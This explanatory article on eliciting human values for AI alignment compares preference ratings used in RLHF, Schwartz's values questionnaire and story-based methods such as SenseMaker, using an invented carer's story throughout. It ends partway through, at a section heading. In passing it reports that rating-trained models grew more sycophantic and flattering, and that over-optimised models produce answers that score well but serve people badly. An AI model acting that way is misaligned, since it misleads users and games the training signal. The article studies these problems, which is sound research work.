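# Eliciting human values from stories rather than ratings for AI alignment

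## How do ratings, surveys and stories each record what a person values?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want and care about. This requires value elicitation, which is any procedure for finding out what matters to a person. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly do this by showing people two answers to the same question and recording which one they pick. Psychologists who study values use questionnaires, which AI researchers sometimes borrow. In narrative elicitation, a person describes an experience in their own words and is then asked what it meant.

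Doreen, an invented carer, looks after her father, who is 84. While he was in hospital with a broken hip, still confused from the anaesthetic, his brother Len died. Doreen kept the news from him for six days, then told him on the Sunday, at home, with her sister in the room. A developer who wanted a chatbot to advise families in this position could try to learn from Doreen by asking her to compare answers, fill in a questionnaire or tell the story.

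### Values, goals, preferences and norms

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers, found the terms "values", "goals" and "preferences" used interchangeably, and proposed a way to separate them. Values, the most general of the three, are abstract guides that people use to form goals and judge possibilities. Goals are specific to a situation and express those values in it. Preferences are priorities between options. By these definitions, Doreen values her father's welfare, her goal was for him to hear the news when he could take it in, and she preferred waiting until Sunday to telling him on the ward. Norms are shared expectations about how people should act, such as the expectation that a family promptly tells a man that his brother has died. McKinlay and colleagues count norms among the ways abstract values take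 a concrete form.

In this scheme, it is much easier to infer a person's preferences from their values than their values from their choices. Someone who knew Doreen's values and situation could make a fair guess at her preference, but they could not tell just from her waiting until Sunday whether she was protecting her father or dreading the scene.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values more narrowly, as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. In their example, a person picking a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend needs it to be open and to allow some intimacy. Only the intimacy criterion is a value, because it concerns something the person wants to honour or cherish. By this definition, Doreen's concern that her father have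 someone beside him was a value, while the ward's visiting hours mattered to her only instrumentally.

Confusing the levels can have practical consequences. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical digital assistant that answers a lecturer's email. When a student asks for more time after a family emergency, the assistant politely refuses because it has a record of the lecturer refusing such requests, but not of the values behind those decisions. The lecturer would have agreed this time.

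Much alignment research gives little help here. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them. Annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. The sample also probably leaned towards preferences, because it consisted of four well-known papers, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, and papers that cite those four. The figures therefore describe one very influential line of work better than they describe all research on values and AI.

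Klingefjord and colleagues define an alignment target as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function, a formula for how well a model is doing. Training then approximately optimises that function. A reward model (explained below) is one such target. A written specification of good behaviour can also serve as one, and so can a moral graph, a network of values whose links show which value people judged wiser in which context. Somebody has to turn Doreen's clicks, scores or stories into an alignment target, and the amount of work this takes varies a great deal.

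### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to train a model on preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to problems that are hard to specify. For example, nobody has a formula for a kind reply to a frightened relative, but most people can say which of two replies is better.

Collecting ratings starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, often a paid contractor, picks the better one. Suppose a woman writes that her uncle has just died, and asks whether to tell her father today, while he is in hospital. Answer A advises her to wait a few days if he is confused, to set a day to tell him and to have someone with him. Answer B advises her to tell him today, gently, because he has a right to know.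 Doreen, the rater, picks A. Her choice becomes a preference label, which usually contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer.

Developers collect many such labels and use them to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The usual rule for connecting scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

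Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% probability that A is preferred. For a 75% preference, the gap d = r(A) − r(B) must satisfy 0.75 = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Then 1 + exp(−d) is 4/3, so exp(−d) is 1/3, and d is ln 3, about 1.10. A 90% preference needs a gap of ln 9, about 2.20.

A reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 5.10 and 4.00 predict the same choices as scores of 1.10 and 0, so a score of 5.10 means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the reward model as a proxy that developers fit to comparisons, and warns against reading it as an absolute measure.

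The training program fits the reward model by logistic regression on score differences. For each label, it computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. With a gap of 1.10 in favour of A, a rater who picks A adds a penalty of about 0.29, and a rater who picks B adds about 1.39. The program adjusts the reward model to make the total penalty small. If 75 of 100 raters pick A, the gap that best fits those labels is again ln 3, or about 1.10. That gap is the same whether 75 raters are certain of A and 25 are certain of B, or all 100 are unsure but lean towards A.

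In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers have to limit this step because the score is only a proxy. A model trained too hard to raise its score ends up giving answers that score well but serve people badly, which Lambert discusses as over-optimisation. Smart and colleagues note that some newer methods drop the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preference data.

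RLHF is now one part of a longer process that Lambert calls post-training. For mathematics or code, developers can also reward a model when a program confirms its answer. A program can't check whether Doreen was right to wait until Sunday, so human judgments, or AI imitations of them, still matter for questions like hers.

Doreen's label records that A beat B for this prompt, but not why. She may have picked A because it told the woman to fix a day, or because it sounded warmer. A rater who believes that nobody should ever give old people bad news would have produced the same label. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes preference labels as judgments that people make under instructions, in a cultural context and often short of time, and warns that a labeler may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that anyone can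 inspect the labels in the dataset, but it is hard to see which values each one represents.

### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

Surveys ask people about their values in general terms. The most influential in this area come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory treats values as broad motives that people everywhere need in order to meet bodily needs, cooperate and keep their groups going. McKinlay and colleagues found that most of the alignment papers they reviewed take their idea of values from Schwartz. His theory arranges values in a circle. A person can usually serve two neighbouring values in one action, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

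*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which covers 19 values with 57 items and takes most people four to eight minutes. Each item describes a person in one sentence, and respondents judge how similar that person is to themselves. An item for conformity, for example, might read "It is important to her never to annoy anyone." The method relies on people being able to recognise their own values in a comparison, even if they have never put those values into words.

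Each value has three portraits. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* lists six possible answers to each portrait, from 1, "not like me at all", to 6, "like me very much". Suppose Doreen answers 6, 6 and 5 to the portraits for benevolence-caring, which Schwartz defines as devotion to the welfare of the people in one's own group. Her average is 5.67. Some people give high answers to everything, so researchers usually correct for this. *Value incoherence precedes value change*, a study of children and adolescents, centred each person's answers on that person's average across the whole questionnaire. If Doreen's average over all 57 items is 4.40, her centred score for caring is 1.27, which means she rated it well above her usual level.

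The questionnaire gives each person a profile of 19 scores, which can be compared with the scores of the many other people who have filled it in. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch tested it on 53,472 people in 32 language versions. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most groups. Clicks on AI answers and collections of stories don't come with a common scale like this.

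Doreen wanted to care for her father, and she also wanted to be someone whose word he could trust. Schwartz's list has a value close to the second wish, benevolence-dependability, which means being a reliable and trustworthy member of one's group. Caring and dependability are both forms of benevolence, and Doreen would presumably score high on both. Her profile would show two strong, compatible values, but not that for six days on the ward she could not fully honour both.

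The questionnaires avoid specifying a context partly by design, because Schwartz conceives of basic values as holding across situations. He accepts that people's priorities in a given situation may vary around their general ones, and notes that researchers can change the instructions to ask about values at work or in the family. Even then, the context is much less specific than a situation such as a confused man on a hospital ward asking after his brother.

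### A person's own story, and stories for machines

Narrative elicitation would begin by asking Doreen about a time when she had to decide whether to tell someone something. Her reply might be a micro-narrative, a short account of one experience:

"My uncle Len died while Dad was on the ward with his hip. Dad was all over the place from the anaesthetic and he kept asking if Len had rung. I said not yet. I told him on the Sunday, at home, with Jean there. He shouted at me, and then he wanted to know about the funeral."

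In the next step, self-interpretation (which practitioners call self-signification), Doreen rather than a researcher says what the story means. She might say that she never doubted he should know but was unsure when, and that "not yet" still bothers her. Some methods have tellers do this by marking a point inside a triad, a triangle with a different meaning at each corner. Others turn the account into a values card, a short text listing what the person pays attention to when choosing by a given value.

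One practical reason to ask people about their experiences is that, according to McKinlay and colleagues, they struggle to express their values without concrete examples. Klingefjord and colleagues built a chatbot that interviews people about their values. If someone cannot say what they pay attention to in a choice, the chatbot can ask for a personal story about a time when they lived by the value in question.

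AI researchers have also used stories for a different purpose, to teach machines acceptable behavior. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology developed a system called Quixote. According to Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), it trains robots to read stories and learn acceptable sequences of events from them. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) uses a dataset drawn from *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic in which one boy behaves badly and the other behaves well. Such stories can teach a machine the norms that a culture teaches its children. They cannot show what matters to a particular person, and their fictional characters cannot be asked what their actions meant to them. Narrative elicitation instead uses a real person's account, such as Doreen's, as evidence of what that person values.

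Doreen's account includes the conditions that the label and the profile leave out: her father was confused, someone could be with him on Sunday, and she told a small lie to get there. But it covers only one case, and a developer cannot subtract it from another carer's story or average the two without first coding both. It does not settle which answer she would want a chatbot to give a stranger, whose father might be very different. She may also have tidied the story as she told it. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites the long-known gap between what people say they prefer and what they do as a reason to distrust preference data. The same concern should apply to what people say about their own past.

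### Do preferences capture the content of values?

The philosophical case against relying on preference labels comes mainly from *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which calls the dominant approach preferentist. This approach assumes that people act more or less to satisfy their preferences, that a numerical function can represent those preferences, and that an aligned AI is one that satisfies them. One preferentist model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. The Bradley–Terry formula is the two-option case of this model.

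Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from how little a preference contains, since mathematically it is only an ordering of two options. The ordering can be read as a disposition to choose, a liking or a considered judgment, but none of these readings includes a reason. Philosophers call such a concept thin. Thin concepts, such as Li's examples "good" and "bad", evaluate a thing but barely describe it, while thick concepts, such as "cruel" and "honest", do both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that most of the values people act on are thick, and that people construct their preferences from them. To judge whether an act was helpful, for instance, a person has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act served that aim.

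They argue that a system with only the person's ordering of answers is therefore unlikely to extend it to new cases in ways the person would endorse. For example, Doreen preferred the answer that advised waiting, but if her father had been clear-headed, she might have told him within the hour for the same reasons.

A second complaint is that some choices involve values that can't be measured on a common scale. A person may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option, yet not regard the two as equal. A single score can't record this, but a rater who must pick A or B will still produce a label.

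Choices have practical advantages over stories. A click takes less effort than a paragraph, and every label has the same form, so labels from thousands of people fit into one dataset. The Bradley–Terry model turns that dataset into a training signal without a separate interpretation step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly explains that pairwise comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit probabilistic models of choice. Lambert adds that people's preferences are often inexpressible, which counts against stories in particular because someone may recognise the better answer without being able to explain it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that reward functions are useful because they are compact, and that any replacement should be compact too.

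A defender of RLHF can go further and argue that a reward model is given the whole text of every answer, so with enough labels it might learn that raters prefer advice to wait when the father is confused but not when he is lucid. The reward model would then contain some of the missing content, even though no single label did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a related proposal, in which concepts such as helpfulness become features that feed into the score. They find much to like in it but think it falls short, because a single score still puts every trade-off on one scale without justifying it. How much this matters for the advice a chatbot gives is an empirical question. Their paper sets out a research agenda and does not test this, and they disclaim any decisive argument.

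Their argument does not lead directly to stories either. For the content of evaluative concepts, they look to what language models have already absorbed from human text, and for alignment targets, they look to norms that the affected people negotiate for each role an AI plays. A developer could also ask raters to write a critique beside each choice. There is a little evidence that such comments provide information that choices lack. McKinlay and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Siebert and others that estimated how people rank their values. Combining people's choices with their stated motivations gave the best estimates, but these were only slightly better than estimates from stated motivations alone. That favours asking people for their reasons, but the study did not address whether a reason attached to a lived experience is worth more than one typed beside a choice.

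## What do ratings and survey answers measure?

To find out how much a preference label leaves out, researchers need people who have both said what they want from an AI and rated its answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents a public dataset, PRISM, with survey responses from 1,500 people from 75 countries and the ratings most of them gave to answers by 21 language models.

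If Doreen had taken part, she would first have filled in a survey. It included sliders from 0 to 100 for statements about what matters in an AI, such as that it "produces factual and informative responses". Her stated priorities are her positions on these sliders, which show how important she says each quality of an AI answer is in general. She would then have had up to seven conversations, some on any subject, some about her values and some about a controversial topic. Up to four models would have answered each opening message, and she would have rated every answer on a line from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software converted each rating to a score from 1 to 100, which she would not have seen. She would have continued the conversation with the model she rated highest. Afterwards she would have scored her favourite opening answer on seven of the surveyed qualities and said how much each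 had mattered to her choice.

Participants had no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so the scores reflect their own standards. They were English-speaking crowdworkers, and the sample leans White and Western. The models date from 2023. They had instructions to keep answers under 50 words, so participants mostly compared short texts.

### What the ratings rewarded

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used PRISM to compare what people say they want with what they rate highly. They analysed 1,396 participants' ratings of 29,347 opening answers, leaving out the other 104 people surveyed, who never held a conversation.

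Raw scores would have been hard to compare, because people use a rating line differently. Suppose Doreen gives four answers 90, 70, 60 and 40, and a sterner rater gives the same four 60, 40, 30 and 10. Both put the first answer 20 points above the second, and they differ only in how generous they are. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each answer only with other answers to the same message, rated by the same person. In simplified form, their model is:

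rating = conversation level + sum of (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + error

The conversation level accounts for a stern rater or a difficult question. The model effect accounts for a general preference for one system's answers, and the position effect accounts for any advantage from an answer's place on the screen. Each weight is the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature, such as length, with the other features held constant.

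Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of each text. Seven were meant to capture the surveyed qualities. For example, a program counted numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative", and cautionary phrases for safety. The survey had no questions about the other five, which were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases of praise or validation, and the language of refusals and disclaimers ("as an AI").

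Length had the largest weight, at 5.56 points. Lists and headings added 1.93 points, and refusal language subtracted 2.14. Among the measures of surveyed qualities, relevance to the prompt had a weight of 3.69 points, coherence 1.58, and cautionary phrases almost none (0.05). The model that wrote an answer and the answer's position on the screen accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven measures of surveyed qualities raised this to 22.6%, adding the other five measures instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding all twelve raised it to 25.6%. About three-quarters of the variation therefore came from other sources, which could include whether the answer was true.

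Most of the text measures were poor proxies for the qualities in the survey, so these results don't show that people care more about length than about facts. The count of numbers and capitalised words barely tracked how factual people found an answer (a standardised association of 0.01), and length tracked it slightly better (0.09). Doreen might prefer a longer answer because it seems better informed, in which case she is using length as a cue rather than valuing it. A reward model trained on her ratings could fit them well by learning to score longer answers higher, and a chatbot trained on those scores might then write longer answers that are no better informed.

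The weights also varied with the situation. Length was worth 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial topics, and also worth more when the person had written a long message. A single figure for how much someone likes long answers would average over these differences.

### Do stated priorities match ratings?

Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who call a quality important also reward it more. With the text measures, they detected no such relationship. On average, a person whose relative priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher gave its text measure 0.09 more points of weight (standard error 0.08).

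Chen and colleagues got a different result when they replaced the text measures with other people's impressions. They used half of the participants to calculate how factual, safe or creative each model's answers had seemed on average. They then applied these profiles to the ratings of the other half, who had never seen the profiles. People who prioritized factuality tended to give higher ratings to models that others found factual. Across the seven qualities, the match averaged 0.93 points, or 0.85 when the analysis also included the text measures. The match disappeared (−0.06) when they paired each priority with the profile for a different quality.

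So the sliders record something real but coarse about what people like. The seven profiles were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 models, so a model people found safe was usually one they also found factual. After Chen and colleagues removed this general impression of quality, the match fell to 0.29, still clearly above zero. The impressions also came only from answers that participants had picked as their favourites, so they may overstate the quality of the weaker models.

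The relative priorities gave no detectable information about how much a person would reward length, but written comments did. A keyword program found that 7% of participants had asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% had asked for longer ones. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations, and this held when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations. The effect was modest, with a shift of one standard deviation towards requests for brevity lowering the weight on length by 0.78 points. The estimate is also rough, because the program missed about four in five of the requests that an independent human reader found. Still, it makes sense that one can learn more about a person's taste for length from a comment like "too long" than from a slider for helpfulness.

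### Predicting one person's choices

A developer might hope to use all this to predict what Doreen in particular will prefer. Chen and colleagues tested such predictions on pairs of answers from conversations they had held back from the model. A pooled model, which applies the same weights to everybody, ordered 65.8% of the pairs correctly. They then added personal information, including stated priorities, demographics, written comments and the person's ratings from other conversations.

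The best of these additions improved accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible pooled model without personal information improved it by 1.11 points. In 1,000 pairs, the simple pooled model would get about 658 right, personal information would add one or two, and the more flexible model would add about 11. Stated priorities did not detectably improve accuracy in any of the four ways Chen and colleagues tried, and adding demographics with experience of AI made predictions slightly worse. Only the gain from written comments had a 95% interval entirely above zero (0.02 to 0.24), and one such result in twelve comparisons could easily be luck.

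Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people in several weights, above all the weight on length. But the median participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate one person's weights reliably. When the researchers split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights in each, the two sets correlated at 0.021 on average. Simulated people with real, stable differences produced similarly low correlations, so the low correlation is at least partly due to a lack of data. Several hundred ratings from Doreen might give a better estimate of her weights, but few users would supply that many.

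In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalized models on the people they were personalized for. In September 2025, about two years after the original PRISM study, they brought back 530 participants from 52 countries. Each person talked with four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The second was the same model trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third had additional settings learned from that person's own ratings. The fourth was given a written description of the person, based on either demographics or a summary of their earlier choices.

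When participants saw the four opening answers, they picked the individually tuned model's 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the ordinary model's 22.0%, and those of the model with the written description 17.7%, against 25% by chance. After full conversations, the individually tuned model scored 5.78 points higher than the ordinary model on a 100-point scale, and the pooled model scored 4.33 points higher. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on other people's ratings along with the participant's own. The written descriptions led to shorter answers, which may explain why they did badly, since each extra 100 characters went with 1.57 times the odds of an answer being chosen.

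Training on ratings also changed how the models behaved. An automatic grader scored the tuned models half a point higher for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) on a ten-point scale, and 0.63 points higher for presenting themselves as a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with more of both traits, even after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for answer length. But participants rewarded specific, tailored content more strongly than either trait, so the ratings also contained a useful signal. Ratings made within an hour can't show whether the same people would want a flattering assistant after a year of using it.

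### Do people repeat their choices?

If a rater picks answer A today and answer B next week, though nothing has changed, a developer cannot tell which label reflects their preference. Retest consistency, which is how often people give the same answer when asked a question again later, limits how well any method can predict their answers.

The best evidence on moral choices comes from questions about kidney transplants. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The researchers repeated six of these comparisons in up to ten sessions over two weeks, swapping the patients' positions and the order of the details so that people would be less likely to recognise the comparisons. In one hard case, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and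 had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and how many hours they could work afterwards. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as how often a person made their most common choice in a given case. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, stability was about 99% for easy cases and 86% to 88% for hard ones. The measure cannot fall below 50%, so these figures make people seem more consistent than they were. Someone who answered the same case 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average. If a person makes their usual choice 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, any two of their answers will match only about 76% of the time.

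*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the case, and again did so more often in hard cases. Models also predicted unstable people's choices less well. Bradley–Terry models trained separately for each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Only about a third of the people who passed the attention checks completed three sessions, so the results may not hold for less patient participants.

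Carelessness is probably not the main reason people's choices change. In the evenly split case, Boerstler and colleagues found that people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. People were least consistent when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Keswani and colleagues found that some people relied on fewer details as the sessions went on, which could mean that they were tired or that they had worked out what mattered to them. A developer should ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that come from working out what matters, but the choices look the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need data on people's reasons.

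Choices between AI answers may be even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called one answer "much better", and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few people, the gap between the last two figures could be chance, but it fits the kidney results. Even within one sitting, people's answers differed depending on how they were asked. When the PRISM-X participants rated four models and then ranked them, the top-rated model also ranked first 68.8% of the time.

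People may not notice when a label misrepresents them, either. In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly replace a person's choice with the option they rejected and see whether the person objects. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not detect such swaps in their own preference labels. It also reports that standard quality measures showed no visible change when reward models were trained on unstable labels.

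### Distortions in survey answers

Survey researchers have studied similar problems for sixty years. One is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related.

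They looked for something similar in PRISM, where some people happened to rate the same exchange, or a very similar one, more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. It seems unlikely that anyone has a settled opinion about a greeting. But some of the differences may come from the study's design. PRISM participants rated each answer beside up to three others, so the same greeting could look better or worse depending on the other answers.

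**Question order** can change answers because earlier questions bring certain considerations to mind. It seems to have mattered little in PRISM's survey, which showed each person the statements in a random order. Chen and colleagues estimated that a statement's position moved its importance score by at most 1.4 points out of 100, with no clear evidence of any effect. This is reassuring for short lists of sliders but is weak evidence about long questionnaires on sensitive subjects.

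Wording had a larger effect in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful a request to an AI is from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they judged to mean the same thing. When one person scored both requests in a pair, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One participant gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The second request may have sounded more like ordinary engineering, but a safety system trained on these scores would learn to treat it as harmless.

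Errors like these do not necessarily cancel out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms participants gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent participants changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of the difference in scores may be a ceiling effect, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing the most inconsistent participants produces a better reward model.

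**Acquiescence** is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. The PRISM-X team showed participants their own 2023 descriptions of a good AI and asked whether these still reflected their preferences. Of the 530 participants, 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed, yet 46.8% edited the text when given the chance. If both figures cover the same people, at least 38.8% did both. This is only weak evidence of acquiescence, because most of the edits were small and a person can agree with a description and still improve it. But it does suggest that the 92% figure overstates how stable people's preferences were. A better test would ask people to write a new description before seeing the old one.

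**Social desirability** is the tendency to give answers that make a person look good. If a survey asked Doreen how much honesty with her family matters to her, she would find it hard to give a low score, whatever she had told her father on the ward. Researchers using the Schwartz questionnaire subtract each person's average score, but this would not remove the bias from Doreen's answers, because it is much stronger for honesty than for something like creativity. Chen and colleagues did not estimate how much it affected answers on PRISM's sliders.

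**Differences in scale use** are easier to see. The average importance score in PRISM was 89.6 for helpfulness and 88.7 for factuality, so many people had pushed those sliders close to the top. Of the 1,396 participants, 33 gave all seven qualities the same score. To remove these differences, Chen and colleagues subtracted each person's average and divided by the spread of that person's scores, which leaves only the relative order and spacing. This affected the findings, because the relative scores gave no detectable information about a person's taste for length, while the raw scores gave some. That was mainly because people who scored "reflects my values" highly rewarded length less. Nobody had predicted that pattern, and it could reflect a real preference or a habit of using the slider.

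Raters can also interpret the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Each could answer consistently over time, so repeating the question would not reveal the misunderstanding, and someone would have to ask them what they meant.

### Whose ratings are they?

Even accurate ratings describe only the people who gave them, and alignment papers often give little information about who those people were. Smart and colleagues audited 94 papers and found that most used preferences as a stand-in for values, and that 91% named no specific group whose values an AI should follow. An exception was the OpenAI paper that introduced RLHF for instruction-following, which states that its procedure aligned the model to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

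Only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters. Most of those had fewer than 100, although one had 13,000. Smart and colleagues also report that 77% of the papers with human raters left out the number, which contradicts the first figure. If 29 papers were the remaining 23%, about 126 papers would have had human raters, but the sample contained only 94. Their annotators agreed on this question only 64% of the time, so it is safest to say that papers often leave out information about raters and not to rely on an exact percentage. The audit also found that 53% of papers treated values as static, an assumption that the kidney studies make harder to defend.

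Some developers now replace human raters with AI models, a trend that Smart and colleagues criticise. PRISM-X tested this directly by having GPT-4o simulate each participant, using their survey profile and the transcripts of their real conversations, and rank the four models. Its overall results had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ones, but it picked the individual's favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Agreement on averages is therefore weak evidence that a simulation can predict what any one person wants. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might do better.

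### What ratings do well

Ratings work best when one answer is clearly better and many people judge it. The kidney studies found almost perfect stability in easy cases. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ordinary comparisons are like this and do not want developers to abandon RLHF. In their account, ratings work when people understand the criterion the same way, already have a view, and can express it through the interface without distortion.

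Pooling ratings also removes much of the inconsistency of individual raters. *LLMAdBench* (2026) measured how people want chatbots to place advertisements in their answers. It repeatedly split the human judgments into random halves and estimated the preferred placements from each half. The two sets of results agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.975 for labeled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabeled ones. A developer choosing one policy for all users could rely on that result even if many raters would later change their minds.

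PRISM-X gives the most practical evidence in favour of ratings. Training on pooled ratings produced a model that people preferred two years later, and the advantage extended to conversations about emotional wellbeing, a subject that PRISM had not assigned. Participants also found personalisation more acceptable when it was based on ratings or stated preferences (an average score of 74.2 out of 100) than when it used methods that infer what they want from things like chat history or psychological profiles (52.5).

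However, pooling removes only errors that differ from person to person. If most raters slightly prefer longer or more flattering answers, adding raters makes the estimate of that bias more precise but leaves it in the training signal.

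## How do people interpret their own stories in a form that can be counted?

Ratings are easy to pool because they all have the same form, but somebody has to turn stories into something countable before a developer can compare Doreen's account with those of 500 other carers. Usually a researcher reads each story and assigns it to categories, which is called coding. With SenseMaker, the best-known alternative, tellers interpret their own stories on a set of scales.

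Dave Snowden, founder of the consultancy Cognitive Edge, developed the tool from work in knowledge management, the study of how organisations keep and share what their people know. According to *Narrative capture*, earlier versions of the method collected anecdotes already circulating in an organisation, without special software. *SenseMaker*, a page on the practitioners' wiki, dates the tool's beginnings to about 2004, when Singapore's intelligence agency encouraged Snowden to develop a way of detecting weak signals, the faint early signs of change. By December 2012, he and Tony Quinlan were using it with the United Nations Development Programme in Bratislava. The aid agency Catholic Relief Services (CRS) has a guide to using it in development programmes, where people can answer on paper, on a tablet or by positioning their bodies. Shift (2021), a non-profit that works on business and human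 rights, describes using it to study relations between workers and supervisors.

### From a prompt to a pattern

Van der Merwe and colleagues (2019), in *Making Sense of Complexity*, divide a SenseMaker project into four steps: designing the questions, collecting stories, looking for patterns and acting on them. The design starts with an open prompt. They advise researchers to invite both good and bad experiences, and to avoid prompts that people can answer with a platitude. People could probably answer "What matters to you in caring for a parent?" with a platitude, but "Tell us about a time when you had to give someone bad news" might avoid this problem. For *Associations between child marriage and food insecurity in Zimbabwe*, interviewers asked people to tell a story about how young people in their community experience marriage. Participants in *Self-interpreted narrative capture*, a study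 of Vietnamese Amerasians (the children of American fathers and Vietnamese mothers), could choose between several prompts.

The teller answers with a micro-narrative, typed, handwritten or spoken, and then gives it a title. Doreen might call hers "Not yet".

In the next step, self-interpretation, the teller answers ready-made questions about the story. Some questions use a slider between two extremes, which practitioners call a dyad. For others, the teller places labelled markers on a canvas with two axes, or ticks boxes for details such as age and how the experience felt. The most distinctive format is the triad, a triangle with a label at each corner. Doreen, for example, might show what mattered in what she did by placing a dot in a triangle labelled "protecting someone", "being honest" and "keeping the family together", nearer to the labels that fitted better. The software would store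 the dot's position as three numbers that add up to 100.

Researchers then plot everyone's dots in the same triangle and look for clusters, gaps and outliers. When they find a cluster, they read the stories behind it and check whether, for example, most of the tellers are over 60. Van der Merwe and colleagues cite a recommendation to collect at least 200 stories. They also suggest that the tellers discuss the patterns in a workshop, and that whoever commissioned the project then tries small changes that might bring about "more stories like these, fewer stories like those".

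Mattila's *In the same and a different boat* describes a trial in which Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, collected 93 stories in a pilot and 258 more through its website. Among people who felt they belonged to Finnish society, 43% called their story positive and 43% called it negative, so the sense of belonging went with very different experiences. Men gave 31% of the answers but made up 57% of the quarter with the weakest sense of belonging. One man described a moment of despair at his warehouse job that a colleague saw and pretended not to notice. Yle could have found the difference between men and women with an ordinary survey, but it would have had to know about this incident already to ask about it.

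### Why every corner of a triad is acceptable

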